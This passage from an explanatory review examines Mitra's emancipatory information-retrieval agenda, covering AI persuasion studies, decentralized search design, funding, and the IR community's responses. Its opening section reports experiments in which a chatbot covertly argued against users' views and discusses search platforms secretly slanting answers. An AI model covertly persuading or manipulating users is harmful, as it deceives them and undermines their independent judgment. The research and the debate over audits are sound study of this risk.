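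The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. But among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

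Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to Mitra's scenario. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

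This makes the strong version of Mitra's scenario, in which hidden tuning reliably changes people's politics, look much less likely. The strong results come from people who sit through a long argument, which a chatbot can't force its users to do. A search answer is also usually too short for the many claims that made AI so effective against the debaters.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little sign that AI messages tailored to the recipient persuaded people much more than a single generic message. This is evidence against Mitra's assumption that detailed personal data would make AI persuasion much stronger. However, a search company knows far more about its users than researchers typically learn from a survey, so it may be able to tailor messages better.

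Some of the concern remains. The covert chatbot could act only when one policy came up, while a search company could slant many subjects for years and choose which pages people see. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson on how search results can influence voting preferences, which the chatbot experiment did not test. A one-point shift in the same direction could decide a close election if it carried over into votes. The experiment also did not test effects on purchases, the other half of Mitra's scenario.

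Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world. This is a fair challenge to the more alarming predictions, although well-hidden persuasion would be hard to spot.

Mitra uses "AI persuasion" for both open and hidden influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction affects the choice of safeguard. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, with an estimated reduction on all 60 British policy issues studied. A platform owner who wanted to manipulate people would not volunteer that intent, so a disclosure rule would need outside audits. Auditors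 could ask the same political question from accounts with different histories and check whether the slant of the answer changes.

Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies could gain power by choosing which positions their models argue for. This supports Mitra's concern about who owns the platforms, even if personalized wording turns out to add little.

### Costs and community

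The remaining two projects are about how researchers work. Mitra wants them to account for the energy and water they use, the people who label their data, and their flights to conferences. He doesn't think greater efficiency will be enough, because when a technology becomes more efficient, people may use it so much more that total consumption rises (the Jevons paradox). If a search engine halves the energy per query but handles three times as many queries, its total energy use goes up by 50%.

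The harms to people include low pay for data labelers, severe mental health problems among some of them, and the use of writers' and artists' work without compensation. Mitra asks the field to give up research directions whose harms include accelerating climate change, but he doesn't say how much harm would rule a project out.

For community building, Mitra sketches a workshop where participants would hear critical talks, imagine different search systems, and work out what research could lead to them. They would then discuss funding and how to protect one another from reprisals. The other projects depend on community building more than the order of the list suggests, because a researcher who refuses military money or audits a powerful company needs another source of income and may need legal help.

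### Freirean design

The seven projects are topics for research. In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra and colleagues discuss how researchers should work on them, and in particular who should make the decisions. They define Freirean design as both a way of designing and a political commitment to letting users take over technologies and help build them. The paper proposes the method but doesn't report a platform built or tested with it. In early 2026, Mitra's *Research Theme* page listed his talks, papers and a workshop on the subject but no prototype, and none seems to have appeared since.

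The method starts from the divide in power between technologists and users. Mitra and colleagues think this divide makes it seem normal to treat users as objects to monitor and model, and that it also shapes the solutions well-meaning researchers pursue. These researchers invent a fairness or safety mechanism and then hope that public pressure, regulation or moral concern within a company will get it adopted. They do not consider whether a company should control the platform in the first place.

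This is why the authors reject the idea of technologists as liberators. They still think research that reduces harm is useful, but expect its benefits to be temporary unless the research is part of a movement against concentrated power. They also doubt that people who depend on the technology industry or military funding will take big risks for other people's freedom.

Technologists' two remaining jobs would be to present the risks of new technology to communities as problems to examine together, and to rebuild the technology so that communities could change it. The main technique for rebuilding it is underdesign, which means deliberately leaving parts of a system open. For example, a platform might provide a shared index but no official ranking. One community could build a ranker for local history, and another could combine that ranker with its own moderation service.

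Participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1960s and 1970s, also involves users. But it typically ends once the design is fixed, and in practice technologists can often overrule the participants. Metadesign, the source of the idea of underdesign, lets users keep redesigning a system throughout its life. Mitra and colleagues depart from metadesign on who is responsible for the result. Gerhard Fischer, one of metadesign's originators, wrote in 2003 that making a system modifiable doesn't transfer responsibility for good design to users, since they generally don't build tools as well as professionals do.

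Mitra and colleagues reply that marginalized communities often have relevant expertise that outsiders overlook, and they cite the Māori Data Governance Model and the ways people in Brazilian favelas have adapted technology. In their view, these communities lack resources and access. This is a good answer for many parts of a platform, such as deciding what to collect or how to moderate it. It is less convincing for running a large index and keeping spam out of it, which also takes specialized skill.

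The authors then pose eight design problems, which expand on Mitra's earlier agenda for decentralized search. Four are about operating and governing the platform:

1. How can the design make it legitimate for marginalized communities to take over and rebuild parts of the platform?
2. How can the platform govern itself democratically, given that oppressors can also use its openness?
3. How can it enforce its rules, for example by quickly removing child sexual abuse material?
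4. What tools would help communities create search experiences that encourage reflection and dialogue?

The other four are about protecting it:

5. How can it resist capture through laws, money, threats or force?
6. How can people still reach it when a government or internet provider blocks it?
7. How can the platform and the people who run it survive political and economic pressure?
8. How can it stop companies from extracting value and giving nothing back?

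Some of these problems have partial precedents. The messaging app Signal offers ways around government blocks, and copyleft licenses require people who distribute modified versions of a work to share them on the same terms. But solving the third problem can make the fifth worse, because a mechanism that can remove abuse material from the whole network within minutes could remove political speech just as fast. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge the danger of rebuilding the machinery of censorship but leave it for communities and researchers to work out.

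### The tensions the authors admit

Community participation could make development very slow. If every pair of communities had to coordinate, ten communities would have 45 relationships to manage and a hundred would have 4,950. Mitra and colleagues speculate that communities could instead build independently and reuse one another's work without asking, much as open-source programmers do. A community could still withdraw its work from a particular combination, but this could break a service that relies on it.

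Another choice is between a platform and a protocol. A protocol is a set of shared rules that lets separately run services work together, as with email. Protocols have no single owner to capture, but the authors doubt that protocols change social hierarchies, and think supporters of protocols often trust market competition too much. They use "platform" as shorthand for whatever solution emerges, which leaves the technical choice open.

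Flexibility can also make a system hard to use. When many people left Twitter for the decentralized network Mastodon in 2022, they had to choose a server before they could start, and many felt unequipped to do so. Mitra and colleagues respond that a platform must stay consistent and easy to use, and must not overload people with decisions. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) includes simple sign-up, familiar interfaces and software that runs on basic devices in its framework of what communities need from decentralized networks, alongside search and governance. An underdesigned search engine would probably need a decent default version for people who don't want to build their own.

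The last conflict is between justice and the law. A government might order the platform to hand over data or remove a community's history. Mitra and colleagues say the platform should respect the law where possible but prioritize human rights and social justice, and that it needs robust procedures for making these decisions. They don't say who would ultimately decide. The risk would also be uneven, because a server operator living under that government could go to prison for a decision that communities elsewhere had voted for.

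## How has the IR community responded, and what are the main objections?

Mitra's proposal reached IR conferences quickly, partly because he helped run several of the events that discussed it. Other researchers share his worries about powerful search platforms but respond to them differently. The proposal's political commitment raises objections that Mitra has only partly answered.

### Workshops and conferences

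The Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne (SWIRL) is an occasional meeting where invited researchers discuss the field's future. At the third SWIRL, in 2018, they named fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency as important research directions, and a year later the FACTS-IR workshop proposed a technical agenda for them. Mitra calls the research that followed a "first wave" and thinks the next SWIRL, in 2025, may have started a second.

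The Search Futures workshops began in between, in response to a different worry. In *Report on the Search Futures Workshop at ECIR 2026*, Azzopardi, Clarke and colleagues (2026) trace the series to the 2023 SIGIR conference, where generative AI had people asking whether IR was still relevant. Mitra co-organized the first workshop, at the European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR) in 2024, and later cited it among the calls for emancipatory values. That reading seems generous given the third workshop, in 2026, whose main questions were about language models. In the one talk that did raise inequality, Leif Azzopardi and Adam Roegiest suggested that people increasingly "grow" information by prompting a chatbot, and that those who do it well will gain an advantage over everyone else. Mitra is more concerned with who owns the chatbot than with unequal skill in using it.

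SWIRL 2025 came closer to Mitra's agenda. The workshop brought together about 60 researchers in February, a month after he posted his preprint on emancipatory IR. *Report from the 4th Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne* (Trippas, Culpepper et al., 2025) lists 19 suggestions made before the workshop for sessions on generative IR and only nine for sessions on ethics, fairness and social responsibility. But one of the opening talks presented emancipatory IR by name, and after a vote on topics, one of the seven focus groups took up "societal, democratic, and emancipatory values". Mitra joined that group and says his preprints informed some of its conversations.

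The group asked IR researchers to state the values behind their work, argue about them, and develop ways to build them into systems. It wanted these values to match "humanistic and emancipatory outcomes", and said making money and pursuing artificial general intelligence both needed scrutiny. Its practical suggestions included studying how the field's values have changed over time and adding reflective questions to peer review.

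However, the group used "values" more loosely than Mitra does, counting even the wish for a search engine that understands one's language as a value. It also suggested that language models could stand in for users who are hard to involve in research. This fits poorly with Mitra's later position that communities should be able to take over a platform, which simulated users can't do.

Mitra had more direct influence on the IR-for-Good track at ECIR 2026, which he chaired with Maria Heuss. The track had previously run alongside the workshops on the last day of the conference, but in 2026 it joined the main program. It accepted 19 of 56 submissions (Anand, Urbano and colleagues, 2026, *Report on the 48th European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR 2026)*). The chairs defined IR-for-Good as work toward "more equitable, emancipatory, and sustainable futures" and said the community should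 keep revising this definition.

They also asked for a theory-of-change section in any paper that proposed a new tool or method, where authors had to explain what social need the work would meet, what conditions it depended on, and what harm it might do. Heuss and Mitra's original announcement, in *What is IR-for-Good?*, required this section, but the conference report they co-wrote mostly says that they encouraged it.

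In one of Heuss and Mitra's examples, a paper claims that a new writing assistant makes workers more productive and so reduces their labor. They would ask who benefits. If an employee who used to write four reports a day can now write eight, her employer could let her go home at noon, but could also demand eight reports or lay off half the team. They would also ask whether anything in the paper's proposal could enforce the better outcome. Few papers about software propose anything that could, so the question would at least discourage inflated claims.

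The track's awards suggest that research interests change more slowly than calls for papers. A separate committee, choosing from the chairs' shortlist, gave the prize to a study measuring political stance in language models and an honorable mention to one on bias in Danish library recommendations. Both titles refer to a property of a system, the kind of target Mitra associates with the liberal frame.

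### JEDI and its search agenda

*Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)* (Mitra, Mckay et al., 2026) proposed a workshop of the same name, which was held at the SIGIR conference in Melbourne in July 2026. The plan was to have short talks in the morning and a draft manifesto by the end of the afternoon, but the manifesto does not seem to have appeared. The Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) scheduled a second workshop for November 6, also with the goal of producing a manifesto. ASIS&T's *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)* says this workshop aimed to get IR specialists working with information scientists, who have criticized search systems on political grounds for longer.

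The group's most ambitious project is JEDI SEIZE, short for "Seize the Means of Retrieval", which is meant to bring researchers together to design decentralized search. Some of its questions are familiar from Freirean design, but others are new, such as how to separate the software from the computers it runs on so that whoever owns the most hardware doesn't end up in charge. The JEDI organizers also want to separate discovery from access. A search could then show that a community archive holds a recording of a ceremony, and the community would decide who may listen to it. They rule out advertising as a source of income. They more broadly want to build such technology together with marginalized communities, but write, "We confess that we do not know how to do this yet."

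JEDI SEIZE has the backing of SIGIR, the professional body that runs the conference of the same name. ACM SIGIR's *SIGIR Futures* describes a program for ambitious projects that community members propose and run, which SIGIR may support with money, mentoring and publicity. SIGIR also selected proposals on research questions that language models leave open and on generative search that uses fewer resources, so its support doesn't commit it to JEDI's politics. The support also comes from a body that Mitra helps lead as its secretary.

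The more independent signs of interest are the SWIRL vote, the decision to put IR-for-Good in ECIR's main program, and the willingness of 64 reviewers and meta-reviewers to work with the new theory-of-change section. These show that the field is open to the discussion, but not that anyone outside Mitra's circle has built or tested a system because of his proposal. Some of the apparent uptake also comes from people who arrived at similar concerns independently. Sanne Vrijenhoek, one of the JEDI organizers, was hosting workshops on the values behind recommender systems in 2023, before Mitra posted either preprint.

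### Other answers to the same worries

Like Mitra, the OpenWebSearch.EU project responds to the power of a few search companies, but it aims for European digital sovereignty, meaning infrastructure that Europe controls. At ECIR, Djoerd Hiemstra described a search engine that people could assemble from parts supplied by many institutions, using public standards. The related #FreeWebSearch Charter, from the Open Search Foundation, promotes transparency and diversity as remedies for political bias and dominant narratives.

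This approach has the advantage of not requiring agreement about who is oppressed. People who disagree about nearly everything else can still want to inspect search engines and choose among several. Europe also has public institutions that could fund and maintain an index.

Mitra and colleagues reply that "Eurocentrism is not a meaningful antidote to American Exceptionalism." They say the global south has 85% of the world's population, and they fear a future in which the United States, the European Union, China and Russia divide control of information among themselves. They also think the Charter's emphasis on diversity risks more of the "bothsidism" that Mitra sees in fairness research.

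A European project doesn't have to represent anyone else to serve Europeans well, and people elsewhere could reuse its standards. But if they reused an index, they would also inherit its gaps, including the languages and websites its builders had left out. Despite their criticism, Mitra and colleagues want the two efforts to cooperate. They expect digital sovereignty to attract far more money than emancipation will, and hope that money will pay for prototypes of technology they need.

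Vrijenhoek and colleagues offer a more pluralist answer in *Recommenders with a Mission* (2021), a paper on news recommendation. They work out what kind of diversity each of several models of democracy requires. Suppose 60% of the public holds one view on a policy, 30% another and 10% a third. Under a participatory model, the recommended articles would roughly reflect those shares. Under a deliberative model, the three views would get equal space, and under a critical model, the recommendations would favor the voices that people hear least. If a designer weighted each view by the inverse of its share, the three views would get about 11%, 22% and 67% of the space. A news organization can choose the model that fits its mission and check its recommendations against it.

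Mitra and colleagues say their own approach fits the critical model. The example shows why that model also needs a theory of power, because the 10% could be a persecuted minority or a small group of white supremacists, and the arithmetic is the same for both. Vrijenhoek collaborates with Mitra, but an editor who rejects his politics could still use these measures.

Madeleine Daepp, a researcher at Microsoft and the nonprofit Public Democracy America, gave the IR-for-Good keynote at ECIR. She had interviewed more than 70 people in Taiwan and India about AI in the 2024 elections. In her slides, *Gemini Hegemony* (Daepp, 2026), she reports that the law, fear for one's reputation and journalists' local knowledge helped limit deceptive deepfakes. She recommends search tools that show disagreement between sources and let people apply their own ranking methods.

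Her opening example complicates Mitra's call for red lines in research. The plant biologist Arthur Galston studied soybean growth in the 1940s because he wanted to feed people, but his work also led to the herbicide Agent Orange. A red line against weapons research would not have stopped his soybean research. Galston concluded that scientists can't avoid responsibility by refusing dangerous projects, because almost any finding can be misused, and that they have to stay involved.

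### A politics for the whole field

Trippas and colleagues warn that making research values explicit could split the community, limit which technical solutions researchers may use and exclude some topics. They add that it is hard to define values that everyone would accept. They were discussing the general idea, not Mitra's version, but their first worry, that the community could split, applies especially to his proposal.

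Mitra answers that the field is already political. In the JEDI proposal, Mitra and colleagues argue that leaving political reflection out of research helps maintain the status quo. This is a good argument against claims of neutrality, but it doesn't show that the field should adopt Mitra's politics. If all research reflects political values, researchers could state their own and let others criticize them, which is roughly what the SWIRL group recommended.

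Mitra would apply his unified critical approach even to work on the data structures behind search indexes, where he suspects hidden assumptions about central control. He says that nobody can impose this approach from above and that it has to spread through education and discussion. That makes it less coercive, but a shared politics would still affect which papers reviewers accept. For example, a researcher might share Mitra's concern for poor communities but think that regulated markets would serve them better than cooperatives. Reviewers in a field committed to anti-capitalism might treat her disagreement about means as a moral failing.

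The JEDI workshop had a rule related to this problem. It barred participants from debating whether any group of people deserves justice, and the organizers would ask anyone who broke it to leave. The rule is reasonable for a one-day meeting of people with a common purpose, and the researcher who favors markets would not have broken it. It would be harder to apply across a whole field, because people often disagree about what justice requires.

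An openly political field might also be easier to attack. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2025 US executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate concepts such as critical race theory and systemic racism. Such a government could use the field's stated commitments as a reason to cut its funding. Mitra could fairly respond that dropping these concepts to protect funding would be a form of the capture he warns about.

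### The power to say who is oppressed

A platform that sides with the oppressed needs some way to identify them. Whoever decides this holds a power that others may try to capture, and Mitra accepts that platform owners must not have it. He and his colleagues also warn that reactionary groups borrow the language of social justice to present themselves as victims. They propose democratic governance informed by critical scholarship, but admit that they have not yet worked out a form of it that resists capture.

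Some cases would be difficult even if everyone acted in good faith. Suppose a persecuted religious minority publishes sermons that condemn homosexuality. Mitra opposes both religious persecution and the oppression of queer people, so his principles give reasons both to protect the minority and to limit the reach of its sermons. A vote among all users might favor the larger group. Scholars could explain the history of both kinds of oppression but would still have to decide how to rank the sermons.

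Conventional platforms also have to make such choices. Mitra and colleagues mention the famous "Napalm girl" photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War, which Facebook removed in 2016 under its nudity rules and later restored. Somebody had to decide whether the picture was child nudity or a record of war, even though a rule against nudity sounds more neutral than a rule against oppression.

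The objection means that a community-run platform would need to publish reasons for its decisions and offer a way to appeal them. It doesn't show that Mitra's approach is worse than the present one, in which companies make these decisions largely in private. Letting communities build their own rankers would help, since one group's decision about the sermons would not bind the others, but rules that cover the whole network would still concentrate power somewhere.

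### Measuring emancipation

Mitra criticizes fairness research for having little evidence of social benefit, so it is fair to ask what evidence would support his own proposal. There is no agreed measure of emancipation. The JEDI organizers' open questions include how to assess a system's contribution to "universal emancipation" and its robustness to capture. Robustness is easier to test, because researchers can attack a prototype and see how it fails.

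The SWIRL group thought the field needed new measures of social impact but shouldn't treat them as the only sign of value. It also warned that a framework based on values could become a bureaucratic burden if nobody evaluated whether it worked.

ECIR's theory-of-change sections could turn into that kind of paperwork. At present they record what authors expect to happen. But in five years somebody could check whether the conditions described in the 19 accepted papers came about, whether anyone used the work, and who benefited. Such a study would show whether writing a theory of change helps researchers predict the effects of their work, though it wouldn't measure emancipation. It would also fit the chairs' plan, since they hope later scholars will test and improve these theories.

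### Money from the institutions it opposes

Mitra wants to free search from large companies and oppressive states, but a search engine needs computers, staff and a steady income. Mitra and colleagues adequately answer the possible charge of hypocrisy by saying that any struggle to change a system has to begin inside it.

The practical difficulty of funding the platform is more serious. It can't use advertising, user fees would exclude poor people, and public money gives governments influence. Mitra and colleagues want many separate sources of funding, so that nobody can control the platform by threatening to withdraw. If no funder provided more than a tenth of the budget, the platform could survive losing any one of them, but it would need at least ten funders willing to pay for something openly opposed to powerful interests. If most of them were in the same country, one law could still stop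 all of those funders from contributing.

Trippas and colleagues warn that academics could lose access to shared datasets and internships if their values clash with those of industry. MS MARCO, for example, is a Microsoft dataset. A field that broke with the large companies would have to replace such resources, and JEDI SEIZE has not yet said how it would pay for them.
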